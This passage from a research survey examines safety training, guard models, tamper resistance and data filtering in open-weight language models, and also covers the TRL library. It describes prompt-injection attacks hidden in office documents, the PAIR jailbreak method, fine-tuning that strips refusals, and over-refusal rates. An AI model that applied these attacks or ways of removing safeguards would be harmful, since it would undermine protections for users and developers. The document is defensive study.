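4. A content classifier removes any answer that it flags as unsafe.

NVIDIA then used reinforcement learning in two safety environments, one to reduce needless refusals and the other to make the model harder to trick into answering requests it should refuse (jailbreaking). It also trained a reward model that can follow written principles, partly to guide how Nemotron 3 Super handles safety topics. This resembles Constitutional AI, although NVIDIA cites its own work on reward models. The grid should record "feedback from written principles" for the family and leave the specific method blank.

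NVIDIA reused this material for Nemotron 3 Ultra, the larger model in the panel. It kept about 45,000 safety examples from Super and translated them into German, Spanish, French, Japanese, Italian and Chinese. It then translated each translation back into English and dropped those whose meaning had changed too much, which removed 10–15% per language. The final set had about 135,000 examples. Super's SFT used more than seven million examples, so its safety set made up less than 1% of the total, assuming each safety example appeared once.

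NVIDIA could use a program to check safety against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model reads. It trained one of its teacher models on office tasks in which a document, such as a résumé or support ticket, contained an instruction to use a sensitive tool that the user's task didn't require. The model passed if it didn't make the attacker's tool call. Another model had repeatedly rewritten each hidden instruction to try to fool Nemotron 3 Nano, and NVIDIA kept only the instructions that succeeded. But Nano is much smaller than Ultra, so some of these attacks may have been easy for Ultra to resist.

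### Guard models

A guard model is a separate classifier that flags policy violations in a user's message, the assistant's answer or both. It does not change the assistant's weights. Meta, for example, offers Llama Guard, a fine-tuned version of its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) tested Llama Guard 3 on requests for help with cyberattacks. When the guard checked both users' messages and the models' answers, violations fell by 50.4% for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 53.9% for the 70-billion-parameter version, but the guard also blocked 10% of borderline but acceptable requests. When it checked only the answers, it blocked 2% of them. Both rates should be lower for everyday questions, but a business would still notice the difference between the two setups.

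Guards often combine the work of several companies. According to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), NVIDIA built one guard on Meta's Llama 3.1 and another on Google's Gemma 3, and trained the second on reasoning generated by Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Alibaba's own guard, YuFeng-XGuard-Reason, outputs its verdict as the first token and adds an explanation only on request. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to make gpt-oss-safeguard, which Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes as a classifier guided by a policy.

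The grid needs a separate column for guard models. Anyone who downloads Llama 3 can run it without Llama Guard, so we can't infer from a guard model's release how the developer trained the main model.

### What the reports say, and at what length

The table gives the panel's safety-training column. It draws partly on facts from the previous two sections and uses "open" in the same way.

| Model | Safety training |
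|---|---|
| Llama 2 | SFT, a safety reward model and context distillation |
| Llama 3 | Safety examples in SFT and DPO |
| Tülu 3 | Safety examples in SFT and DPO |
| Phi-4 | A small share of the pairs in the first DPO round |
| DeepSeek-R1 | A safety reward model in the last reinforcement learning stage |
| gpt-oss | Deliberative alignment |
| Olmo 3 | About 6% of DPO prompts |
| MiMo Flash V2 | A safety teacher, with answers scored against rubrics |
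| Nemotron 3 Ultra | SFT, reinforcement learning and a teacher for prompt injection |
| Inkling | "Mitigations", method not named |
| GLM-5 | Open, but not among the goals of its general reinforcement learning stage |
| DeepSeek V4 | Open, but absent from the main account of post-training |
| Qwen2, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GLM-4.5, Kimi K2.5 | Open |

At least nine of the 18 models had some safety training, and all 18 may have. The extent varied widely. The nine include both Phi-4, where safety was a very small part of training, and Llama 2, which had a separate reward model for safety.

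Reporting on safety training can be uneven even within one company, as DeepSeek's documents show. Its R1 report describes the safety reward model and is unusually frank about needless refusals, attributing a lower score on a Chinese test of factual questions to refusals learned during safety training. *DeepSeek-V4* has no heading for safety in its table of contents. Its introduction lists domains for the specialist models such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following, and its evaluation covers subjects such as Chinese writing and office work but not refusals.

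NVIDIA describes the safety examples for Nemotron 3 Ultra in two paragraphs and the prompt injection teacher in three. But its main benchmarks don't test whether the finished model refuses harmful requests, so readers can't tell how well the training worked.

By contrast, the four-paragraph safety section of Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists tests for flattery, manipulation, dangerous knowledge and deception, among others, but its only description of training is that the company "applied mitigations". The company's post on open weights adds that four outside organizations tested the model before release. The company's own tests paired harmful prompts with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages, using text, images and audio.

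Outside the panel, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the American company Reflection, has a safety chapter of about 40 pages, but only about three cover safety training. The rest mostly covers tests, including some by the outside firms Gray Swan and Irregular. So even a long safety chapter may give the coder only a short passage to work from.

### How well the released models refuse

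Some of the missing scores appear in other companies' documents. Thinking Machines' card for Inkling reports the same three safety scores for several models, including four from the panel. Two of the scores come from FORTRESS, a benchmark by the data company Scale AI. According to Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026), FORTRESS has 500 dangerous prompts, often disguised, and 500 harmless prompts that resemble them. The third score comes from StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. Higher scores are better in every column.

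| Model | FORTRESS, dangerous | FORTRESS, harmless | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 78.0% | 95.9% | 98.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 77.6% | 90.5% | 98.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 54.1% | 98.3% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.0% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | 96.0% | 55.1% | 98.7% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro does as well as Inkling on StrongREJECT, even though V4's report describes no safety training. A model trained only to predict web text would be unlikely to score that well. DeepSeek may have trained V4 to refuse without reporting it, or V4 may have learned to refuse from synthetic data. Either way, recording "no" for V4's safety training would probably have been wrong.

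FORTRESS separates the models much more clearly. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 answer nearly all the harmless prompts but do poorly on the dangerous ones. Claude Fable 5 has the opposite problem, and its 55.1% on harmless prompts would make it an exasperating assistant for someone who works in, say, chemical safety. Inkling and Nemotron 3 Ultra are almost level on the dangerous prompts, yet Nemotron does about five points worse on the harmless ones. So a developer can reduce needless refusals without necessarily giving up safety, although four open-weight models can't show which training method achieves it. (Thinking Machines published these figures to present its own model, and the other developers might have chosen different tests.)

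### Algorithms, datasets and benchmarks

Academic safety research can reach a released model when its developer trains with an academic algorithm, uses an academic dataset, or tests the model on an academic benchmark. The evidence so far only partly supports the expectation that datasets and benchmarks are adopted more widely than algorithms. That expectation is plausible because a company can use a dataset or benchmark without changing its training method.

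| Work | Kind | Origin | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Algorithm | University-led | Safety pairs for Llama 3 and Tülu 3 |
| PAIR | Algorithm | University-led | Jailbreaks for training Nemotron 3 Super |
| Context distillation | Algorithm | Company-led | Llama 2 |
| Deliberative alignment | Algorithm | Company-led | gpt-oss, Nemotron 3 Super |
| Harmful Tasks, Red-Team-2K | Datasets | University-led | Several Nemotron models |
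| WildJailbreak | Dataset | Mixed | Tülu 3 |
| XSTest | Benchmark | University-led | NVIDIA's guard model |
| StrongREJECT | Benchmark | University-led | Inkling |
| FORTRESS | Benchmark | Company-led | Inkling, Nemotron 3.5 |

**Algorithms.** More developers have used DPO to train safety behavior than have used any academic dataset in the table, but DPO is a general method that also works for safety. PAIR, from the University of Pennsylvania, is the only university-led algorithm here designed specifically for safety work. It is an attack in which one model keeps rewriting a harmful request until another model complies. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* describes using a process based on PAIR against an early version of the model and training on the prompts that worked. The defenses that developers name came mostly from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI.

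NVIDIA took safety prompts from four published collections. Two came from companies, and university researchers led the other two, Harmful Tasks and Red-Team-2K. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) traces 4,000 of its safety examples to Nemotron 3 Nano and names the same four collections. NVIDIA also kept them for Super, then reused Super's safety set for Ultra. This is good evidence that data is kept from one model to the next, but all these models come from one company. The Ultra report mentions only "diverse sources", so a coder can find the academic data only by following its reference to Super.

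For Super, NVIDIA also took only the prompts from academic datasets and generated new responses according to its own policy on which prompts the model should answer. Developers may therefore leave out a dataset's labels or model answers, even if researchers put most of their effort into them.

Benchmarks spread between companies more easily. NVIDIA tests its latest guard model on XSTest and WildGuard, among many others, and separately measures false alarms on harmless inputs, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026). XSTest is an academic set of prompts that includes safe questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process. Thinking Machines uses StrongREJECT.

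Widely used benchmarks don't always distinguish well between models. All nine models on the Inkling card score between 98.0% and 99.8% on StrongREJECT, while their scores on the dangerous FORTRESS prompts range from 36.0% to 96.0%. Any count based on developers' reports will also favor benchmarks, because developers need to name a test for its score to be meaningful but can describe their training data simply as "diverse sources".

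Among methods and materials made specifically for safety, academic datasets and benchmarks have been adopted more widely than academic defenses. The difference disappears if DPO is included. The count also leaves out research that starts from released models. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) applies a new method to Nemotron 3 Nano, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b to make them less sycophantic, meaning less likely to agree with a user's mistaken hint. It also checks whether they get worse at science, math or following instructions. Users could benefit from such work even if the original developer never adopts it, as long as somebody releases the improved weights.

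### Hardening Nemotron after release

On December 1, 2026, Scale AI published an account of this kind of training on two newer NVIDIA models. It trained Nemotron 3.5 Lightning with SFT on dangerous, borderline and harmless prompts from its own red team, a group that tries to make models misbehave. It then added synthetic reasoning examples and continued with DPO. The risk score below comes from the dangerous half of FORTRESS, and lower is better.

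| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 56.4 | 38.1 |
| Thinking on | 25.8 | 15.3 |

Letting the original model think before it answered cut the risk by 30.6 points, more than the extra training did in either mode. That fits the idea behind deliberative alignment, although Scale didn't set out to test it.

With thinking on, SFT alone lowered the risk score to 20.8 without making the model refuse more often. Further training lowered the risk score by another 5.5 points, but the over-refusal score rose from 8.0% to 12.5%, or roughly 22 more refusals on the 500 harmless prompts.

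Scale used GSPO, the Qwen team's successor to GRPO, to train Nemotron 3.5 Bolt not to profile people, for example by guessing which job candidates were born abroad. It wrote 260 profiling requests and paired each with a lawful version of the same task that involved no profiling. Bolt declined 8% of the profiling requests before training and 59% afterward, and it completed 99.8% of the lawful versions both times. It declined 54% of the profiling requests in tenant screening and enforcement, two areas Scale had left out of the training data, so it had learned more than a list of forbidden tasks. After training, it still failed to decline about four in ten profiling requests on the first try. Scale also reports that the share of planted token-wasting instructions that Bolt ignored rose from 47% to 93%.

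All of this evidence comes from Scale, which wrote FORTRESS and the profiling test, built the training data, ran the training, graded the results, and sells safety data. Its training prompts and benchmark may share a style that attackers outside the company don't use. Scale does report unfavorable side effects, including slightly more refusals of harmless requests on another benchmark after the profiling training.

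The profiling run took 27 GPU-hours and cost about $186, whereas the reinforcement learning run for Olmo 3.1 took roughly 150,000 GPU-hours. At about $186, almost any university group could try a safety method on a current open-weight model. Undoing a model's safety training can also take few resources. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough.

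## Safeguards meant to survive changes to the weights

Refusal training teaches a model to decline a dangerous question, but it mostly leaves the knowledge needed to answer it in the weights. This is tolerable when a company runs the model on its own servers, because outsiders can't alter the weights and the company can filter requests and watch for misuse. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can keep training it, and refusals are among the behaviors that further training removes most easily.

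*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained a private copy of gpt-oss until it refused almost no unsafe requests, without damaging its performance on a hard science benchmark. The deliberative alignment that OpenAI used for gpt-oss therefore affects people who run the model as released, but it does little to stop someone who is prepared to retrain it. Guard models don't stop such a person either, since users can leave them out. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, guard models still help against accidents and unsophisticated misuse.

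Tamper resistance is how much change to the weights a safeguard can withstand. Researchers usually measure it in training steps (updates to the weights) or tokens of training text. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make harmful retraining burdensome. Tse and colleagues note that retraining the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which limits who can do it. But one person who succeeds can share the altered copy as freely as the developer shared the original.

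### Unlearning and simulated attackers

Unlearning methods are meant to remove knowledge from a model after pretraining. In circuit breaking, one of the stronger methods, researchers train small additions to the network on harmless and hazardous text. The additions preserve the model's internal activations on harmless text but push them in an unrelated direction on hazardous text, so that the model can't process the hazardous material properly.

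A second approach is to rehearse the attack during training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call their version tampering attack resistance (TAR). It works as follows:

1. The developer starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning or refusal training.
2. A simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model for several steps.
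3. The developer measures how far the attack succeeded.
4. The developer adjusts the original model so that the same attack would have achieved less, then repeats the process with other simulated attackers.

TAR looks for the weights θ that minimize

λ₁ × average of L_resist(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

where attack(θ) stands for the weights after an attack, the average runs over the simulated attackers, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two goals. L_resist is low if the safeguard still works after the attack. L_retain is low if the model, before any attack, still predicts harmless text well and processes it much as it did at the start. Without L_retain, the developer could get perfect resistance by overwriting the weights with noise, and nobody would want the result.

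The choice of L_resist mattered a great deal. Earlier work had tried to maximize the attacker's prediction error. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of the attack, and the attacker soon recovered. For hazardous knowledge, they instead rewarded entropy, a measure of how evenly the attacked model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. With only four possible tokens, for example, an attacked model that gives each one 25% has an entropy of 1.39, while one that gives the correct token 97% and the others 1% each has an entropy of 0.17. L_resist is the negative of the entropy, so training favors the first model, which has learned nothing useful from the attack. For refusals, the team used the DPO loss as L_resist, which gives DPO a second possible route into safety training.

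Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 attacks, including many they had not used in training, and reported that it withstood hundreds of fine-tuning steps. It was far more resistant than 12 earlier safeguards at similar levels of general ability.

Other researchers got less encouraging results with TAR. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier evaluations, one of them partly by the same researchers, in which TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning and made models less fluent and less capable at unrelated tasks. The researchers left TAR out of their comparisons because it needed a lot of compute and was delicate. Casper and colleagues describe this as a pattern across the field. Papers that propose a defense often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but when other teams attack the same kinds of defense,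 the best ones last only several hundred steps.

One likely reason is that each of these methods trains against a narrow class of attacks, and a real attacker can use a different one. Casper and colleagues suggest simulating more varied attacks or running the defense for much longer, perhaps during pretraining. They also acknowledge that post-training may be fundamentally unable to remove some kinds of knowledge. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) pursues larger simulated attacks, and *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why defenses erode under continued training.

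### Filtering the pretraining data

It may be easier to keep knowledge out of a model than to remove it later. O'Brien and colleagues at the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The models had the same design and were trained on the same amount of text, 550 billion tokens, but for some of them the researchers first filtered out documents about biology that could be relevant to biological weapons.

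The researchers worked with a harmless stand-in for the dangerous material. WMDP-Bio is a multiple-choice test of expert biology knowledge that correlates with hazardous knowledge without being hazardous itself, and it comes with a collection of related scientific papers. The filter had two stages:

1. A language model drew up a blocklist of about 6,000 terms from 24,453 of those documents. A simple text search then approved any training document that contained fewer than two of the terms, which covered about 91.6% of the pretraining data.
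2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labeled documents, could review the rest and rescue the harmless ones.

For the first 500 billion tokens, the team used only the blocklist and removed every document it caught, 8.4% of the total. It tried two filters on the final 50 billion tokens, where developers usually concentrate higher-quality and specialized text. The strong filter again used only the blocklist and removed 9.4% of the documents. The weak filter added the classifier, which reduced the share removed to 5.0%.

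The classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the computation needed to train a model, and the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs. The filter reads each document once regardless of the model's size, so the share should be about a tenth as large for a model with ten times as many parameters trained on the same data. A bad filter is a larger risk for a developer. Casper and colleagues point out that the problem may only become apparent at the end of a long training run, and fixing it could mean starting again.

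O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer on WMDP-Bio scored 46%, when random guessing would score 25%. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer separately, and the filtered models scored at chance on it. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the paper, reports that the weak filter had no notable effect on unrelated knowledge, while the strong one slightly lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects.

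The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the kind of papers the filter had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. All the models improved on WMDP-Bio, but the filtered ones stayed noticeably below the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking without filtering lost its effect after a small amount of the same training. It even wore off when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles, though the same fine-tuning made no difference to the filtered models. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering improved on post-training methods by more than an order of magnitude.

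"Resistance" here means that an attacked model still has less of the hazardous knowledge than one that never had the safeguard, even if the attack taught it some. The full attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, so computing costs would deter few attackers. O'Brien and colleagues think that data is the more serious obstacle. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and gathering truly hazardous material might take even more expertise. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much of this material an attacker would need.

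A filtered model can also use information that someone gives it. The team had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then gave the models the abstract that contained each answer. The filtered models did almost as well as the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking prevented this. The combination was generally the strongest defense they tested, but no model withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. This weakness matters more as developers give models search tools. However, people can use a search engine without a model, and Casper and colleagues say that nobody has directly tested whether a large model that lacks expertise in a field is also worse at finding information about it.

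The experiments also used small models without chat training and tested them only on question answering. Better attacks might still succeed where the tested ones failed. The team also tried adding false information about the filtered topics, but this didn't help and often increased the filtered models' scores.

Filtering also seems to work for only some kinds of content. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from another group that had filtered out toxic and harmful text, and found no consistent gain in resistance to fine-tuning. They suspect that a model needs precise facts from a small set of documents to answer a technical question, but can pick up rudeness or a habit of complying with requests from almost anywhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also reports that filtering seems more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviors.

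There is some evidence on whether the results would hold at other sizes. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied filters that act on individual tokens instead of whole documents. They found that filtering reduced unwanted abilities more in larger models, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). Their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, while Inkling has 975 billion.

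Developers already filter the training data for some biological models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences. Evo 2 and ESM3-open, both downloadable, were trained without certain viral data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that Evo 2's filter was not tamper-resistant under some circumstances, although the tests of one important ability covered only a single virus.

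### What ten developers reported

Casper and colleagues audited ten model families, which gives some idea of whether any of this had reached widely used language models. Among organizations that had released a foundation model in 2025, they took the ten with the most Hugging Face downloads as of October 15 and chose each one's most popular new family.

The documents for six of the ten models mentioned curating data for safety. IBM's for Granite 3.3 had a section on it, those for gpt-oss, Phi-4 and Nemotron Nano had a paragraph each, and those for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 had one to three sentences. The documents for DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.5, EXAONE Deep and LLaDA did not mention it. Fewer than six may describe filtering pretraining data, because some of these passages are about data for later safety training, which is much easier to undo.

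None of the ten mentioned tamper-resistant training. One, gpt-oss, came with tests of what happens after harmful fine-tuning. (Several of the auditors have a stake in this research. Casper and O'Brien led *Deep Ignorance*, and Dan Hendrycks helped supervise TAR. But anyone can check the counts against the same documents.)

Ten is a small number from which to conclude that something never happens. If a fraction p of all open-weight models mentioned tamper-resistant training, the chance of finding no mention in ten randomly chosen models would be

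(1 − p)¹⁰

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.26, so a random sample with no mentions would still be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate of up to about 26%. The audit took the most popular model from each of the most popular organizations, not a random sample, so the 26% doesn't apply to open-weight models in general. The audit also counts mentions rather than use, so actual use could be higher.

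### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Wallace and colleagues considered a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could retrain gpt-oss but could not build a similar model from scratch. To simulate this attack, they used OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods to train copies of gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They did not release these copies.

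They compared the results with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" threshold for dangerous capability. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. On tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek-R1 with web browsing. The cybersecurity copy scored below o3 throughout, and none of the models completed a simulated network attack without hints.

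OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its internal safety group reviewed this work and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High level. The findings contributed to the decision to release it. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the other open-weight models in the same way, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. But their training dataset was fairly small, and they acknowledge that a different attack might have achieved more. They also warn against relying only on comparisons with existing models, because each release in a series could add a little risk until the total was large.

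The study also tested part of OpenAI's data filtering. OpenAI had reused a filter from GPT-4o to remove hazardous text from the pretraining data and had cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To test the cut, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability without the same cut. After they removed both models' refusals, the models did about equally well on biology, so the cut had no substantial effect.

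The apparent conflict with *Deep Ignorance* may arise because the two interventions were very different. *Deep Ignorance* removed nearly every document that its blocklist caught, including many harmless ones, whereas a model trained on half of a large biology dataset is still trained on a great deal of biology. The two models in the gpt-oss comparison may also have differed in other ways, while *Deep Ignorance* changed only the data. The gpt-oss comparison is decent evidence that halving the data isn't enough, but much weaker evidence about the filter for hazardous text. Wallace and colleagues say that adding back the documents that filter removed might have made their attack stronger.

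### Inkling and the panel's tamper-resistance column

Thinking Machines released Inkling in July 2026, almost a year after *Deep Ignorance* came out. Inkling's model card has one sentence on data filtering, which states that data processing "may include" filtering "to advance safety or other objectives". The company's *Training Data Documentation* is no more specific. Willison (2026) remarked in *Inkling*, a blog post about the release, that the card was much shorter than usual for an American AI lab.

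Thinking Machines tested the effects of tampering with Inkling. Its post on open weights describes a fine-tuning study meant to draw out the model's worst-case capabilities, and the model card mentions versions with their refusals suppressed. FAR.AI, a safety research organization, separately tested the model for dangerous knowledge of weapons-related science and cybersecurity. Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. OpenAI had relied partly on the same argument, which depends on what other developers have already released.

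Thinking Machines also wants to know whether filtering or post-training can reduce dangerous capabilities that depend on specialized knowledge, but calls this "an active research question rather than an established solution". A month later, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 in computing credits for work on open-weight safety. Its suggested topics include classifiers for hazardous data and tamper-resistant training, and it cites *Deep Ignorance* and TAR.

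In November, Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced that the company would first offer its next model only through its own service and release the weights after outside safety testing. This kind of staged release was another safeguard that Casper and colleagues had found in none of their ten families.

The table combines the audit with Inkling's documents. "Not checked" means that a model's documents still need to be searched for these safeguards, and corresponds to "open" in the earlier tables.

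| Model | Data curation for safety | Tamper-resistant training | Tampering tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | A paragraph | Not stated | Not stated |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Qwen3 | One to three sentences | Not stated | Not stated |
| Gemma 3 | One to three sentences | Not stated | Not stated |
| gpt-oss | A paragraph | Not stated | Separate paper |
| GLM-4.5 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
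| Inkling | One hedged sentence | Not stated | Fine-tuning study |
| Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen2, Tülu 3, DeepSeek-V3, Olmo 3 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| MiMo Flash V2, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

Tamper-resistant training therefore has no confirmed use in the panel, and the bounds on its use run from 0% to 100%. It does reach the lowest level of uptake, because the gpt-oss study cites TAR. Inkling is the only 2026 model with entries so far, and one model is too few to show a change since the audit. Z.ai helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, which lists tampering among the main misuse risks of open weights. That shows the company takes the problem seriously as of November 2026, but it isn't evidence of how Z.ai trained GLM-5.

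### Not used, not documented or not ready

Casper and colleagues offer three explanations for the lack of reporting on these safeguards. Developers may not be using them widely, they may be using them without saying so, or effective methods may not exist yet. The evidence suggests that the explanation differs between filtering and tamper-resistant training.

Poor documentation explains much of the gap for filtering. OpenAI confirms that it filtered the data for gpt-oss but doesn't report how much text it removed. The UK AI Security Institute notes that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have reported investigating filters, but that the details of their methods and results remain private. EleutherAI suggests that companies want to protect their pretraining methods from competitors and that describing their data could expose them to copyright lawsuits. The cost of pretraining has kept most academic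 and nonprofit researchers from studying filtering themselves. Developers probably filtered the data for some models whose documents don't mention it, but how thoroughly they did so is unknown.

Secrecy is a weaker explanation for the absence of tamper-resistant training. A developer could describe such training without revealing anything about its pretraining data, and would have good reason to advertise a safeguard that survived an attack. OpenAI published a paper about attacking gpt-oss and did not claim that the model had such a safeguard. The paper's conclusion gives TAR as an example of the approaches that developers will probably need for future releases, which suggests that gpt-oss did not already have this protection. This is not the explicit statement needed for a "no" in the grid, but it is much more likely that OpenAI did not use tamper-resistant training.

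The best-supported reason developers don't use these methods is that the methods aren't ready. Outside testers have repeatedly broken them, and the defenses that last longest tend to damage the model. A developer would be giving up quality for protection that might delay an attacker by minutes. Casper and colleagues add that companies currently have little incentive to develop better methods (those with significant drawbacks tend to spread slowly anyway).

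It is too early to conclude that developers rejected *Deep Ignorance*. The paper appeared in August 2025, the same month as gpt-oss, too late to influence any of the audit's six panel models. TAR, by contrast, had been public for a year by then. The 2026 models are a fairer test of large-scale filtering, but nobody has yet recorded an entry for five of the six.

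## What software frameworks show about uptake

Software frameworks supply the evidence for the "available" level of uptake. They could also influence uptake, because a method that takes ten lines of code to try is more tempting than one that takes a month to build.

The best-documented case is TRL, a post-training library that Hugging Face maintains. *TRL v1.0*, the release announcement from March 31, 2026, reports more than 75 methods and three million downloads a month. TRL also affects people who didn't choose it, because Unsloth and Axolotl, two projects with thousands of users between them, run on its code. When Hugging Face renamed an option or changed a default in TRL, those users' training could break too.

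### Stable and experimental methods in TRL

The 75 methods are not 75 separate programs. After version 1.0, the main list in Hugging Face's *TRL* documentation had 16 trainers, each of which carries out one kind of training. Many of the other methods are settings. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, which matches papers to TRL code, gives these examples for the GRPO trainer:

- GSPO needs only a few changed options.
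- IcePop is also an option, and the example values match the threshold that Z.ai used for GLM-5.
- TRL supports four of DAPO's five components. It lacks the one that skips groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong.

A coder who looked only at the names of trainers would miss all three. A plain "yes" for DAPO would also be slightly wrong.

Hugging Face divides TRL into a stable part and an experimental part. Changes to the stable part follow semantic versioning, a convention for numbering releases so that users can tell when an update may break their code. Experimental methods can change or disappear in any release. In version 1.0, the stable part included SFT, reward modeling, DPO, GRPO, RLOO and close variants of these methods.

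RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) is a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in its group. If four answers get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the first is compared with an average of 0.33, so its advantage is +0.67. Each wrong answer gets −0.67. GRPO would give +1 and −1. Moonshot's method for Kimi K2.5 would give +0.5 and −0.5, which are RLOO's values multiplied by a constant.

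Hugging Face decides whether to promote a method by weighing how many people use it against how much work it takes to maintain, so a method can become stable because it is popular or because it is easy to maintain. RLOO's code duplicates large parts of GRPO's almost line for line, so maintaining it adds little work. RLOO does not appear in any of the panel entries so far, so ease of maintenance may explain its stable status better than demand from large developers does.

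Hugging Face also adds methods before it knows whether anyone will want them, because waiting would make TRL irrelevant "within months". Some additions fail. The team built a common interface for judges (models that evaluate other models' answers), found that it was "never really used", and left it in the code mostly as a leftover. (Version labels need similar care. The package listing in von Werra's *trl 1.0.0* (2026) still gives the software's status as "Pre-Alpha".)

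### KTO and distillation become stable

TRL added a trainer for KTO, which learns from single answers labeled good or bad, in version 0.8.0, according to Hugging Face's release notes, *New Trainer*. It added one for ORPO in 0.8.2, according to Hugging Face's *ORPO Trainer & Vision LLMs support for SFTTrainer, KTO fixes*. In version 0.26.0, the team moved both trainers to the experimental part of TRL, along with PPO and GKD, according to Hugging Face's *Releases*. KTO was promoted back out of the experimental part in 2026.

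The March announcement named KTO as one of the next candidates. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* documentation for version 1.5.1 still warned that KTO was experimental, but it called promoting KTO "a high-priority task" and included a plan to rewrite it to match the core trainers. By the time 1.10.0 was the latest release, the development version of Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* page had no warning and credited a developer with the rewrite. Hugging Face's *TRL* package page for version 1.11.0 also shows KTO being imported from the main library.

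The distillation trainer was promoted faster. Hugging Face's *Distilling 100B+ Models 40x Faster with TRL* (2026) presented it on April 12 as a way to learn from teachers with more than 100 billion parameters, and the example code imported it from the experimental part of TRL. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation Trainer* documentation, it was still experimental in version 1.6.0 and was announced as stable in version 1.11.0. Version 1.11.0 came out before September 10, when Dirhoussi's *Async GRPO with LoRA across HF Jobs* (2026) described a feature of version 1.14. Both promotions therefore happened within six months of version 1.0.

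The table compares the later trainer list in Hugging Face's *TRL* documentation, plus one experimental trainer documented separately, with the panel's entries so far.

| Status in TRL | Confirmed use in the panel | No confirmed use yet |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | SFT, reward modeling, DPO, GRPO, on-policy distillation | RLOO, KTO |
| Experimental | PPO, online DPO, MOPD | ORPO |

A coder can't infer from a method's status in TRL whether developers have used it, even for important models. TRL lists PPO as experimental, although Llama 2 and Tülu 3 were trained with it. KTO is listed as stable, but no panel developer reports using it to train released weights.

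A framework may support only part of a method. According to Hugging Face's *Async Distillation*, the experimental trainer for MOPD, the multi-teacher method that Xiaomi introduced with MiMo Flash V2, covers only the final stage. The user first has to train the specialist teachers and run each one on a server. The trainer then sends each of the student's answers to one matching teacher. By default, the teacher returns probabilities for only its eight most likely tokens at each position, while DeepSeek compared the entire vocabulary for V4.

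Someone who keeps the trainer's default loss is also training with a different objective from the one in the MOPD paper. The paper uses reverse KL divergence, which averages the difference between the two models over the student's probabilities. The trainer defaults to forward KL, which averages over the teacher's. In the earlier example, where the student's probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5 and the teacher's are 0.9 and 0.1, reverse KL is 0.51 and forward KL is 0.37.

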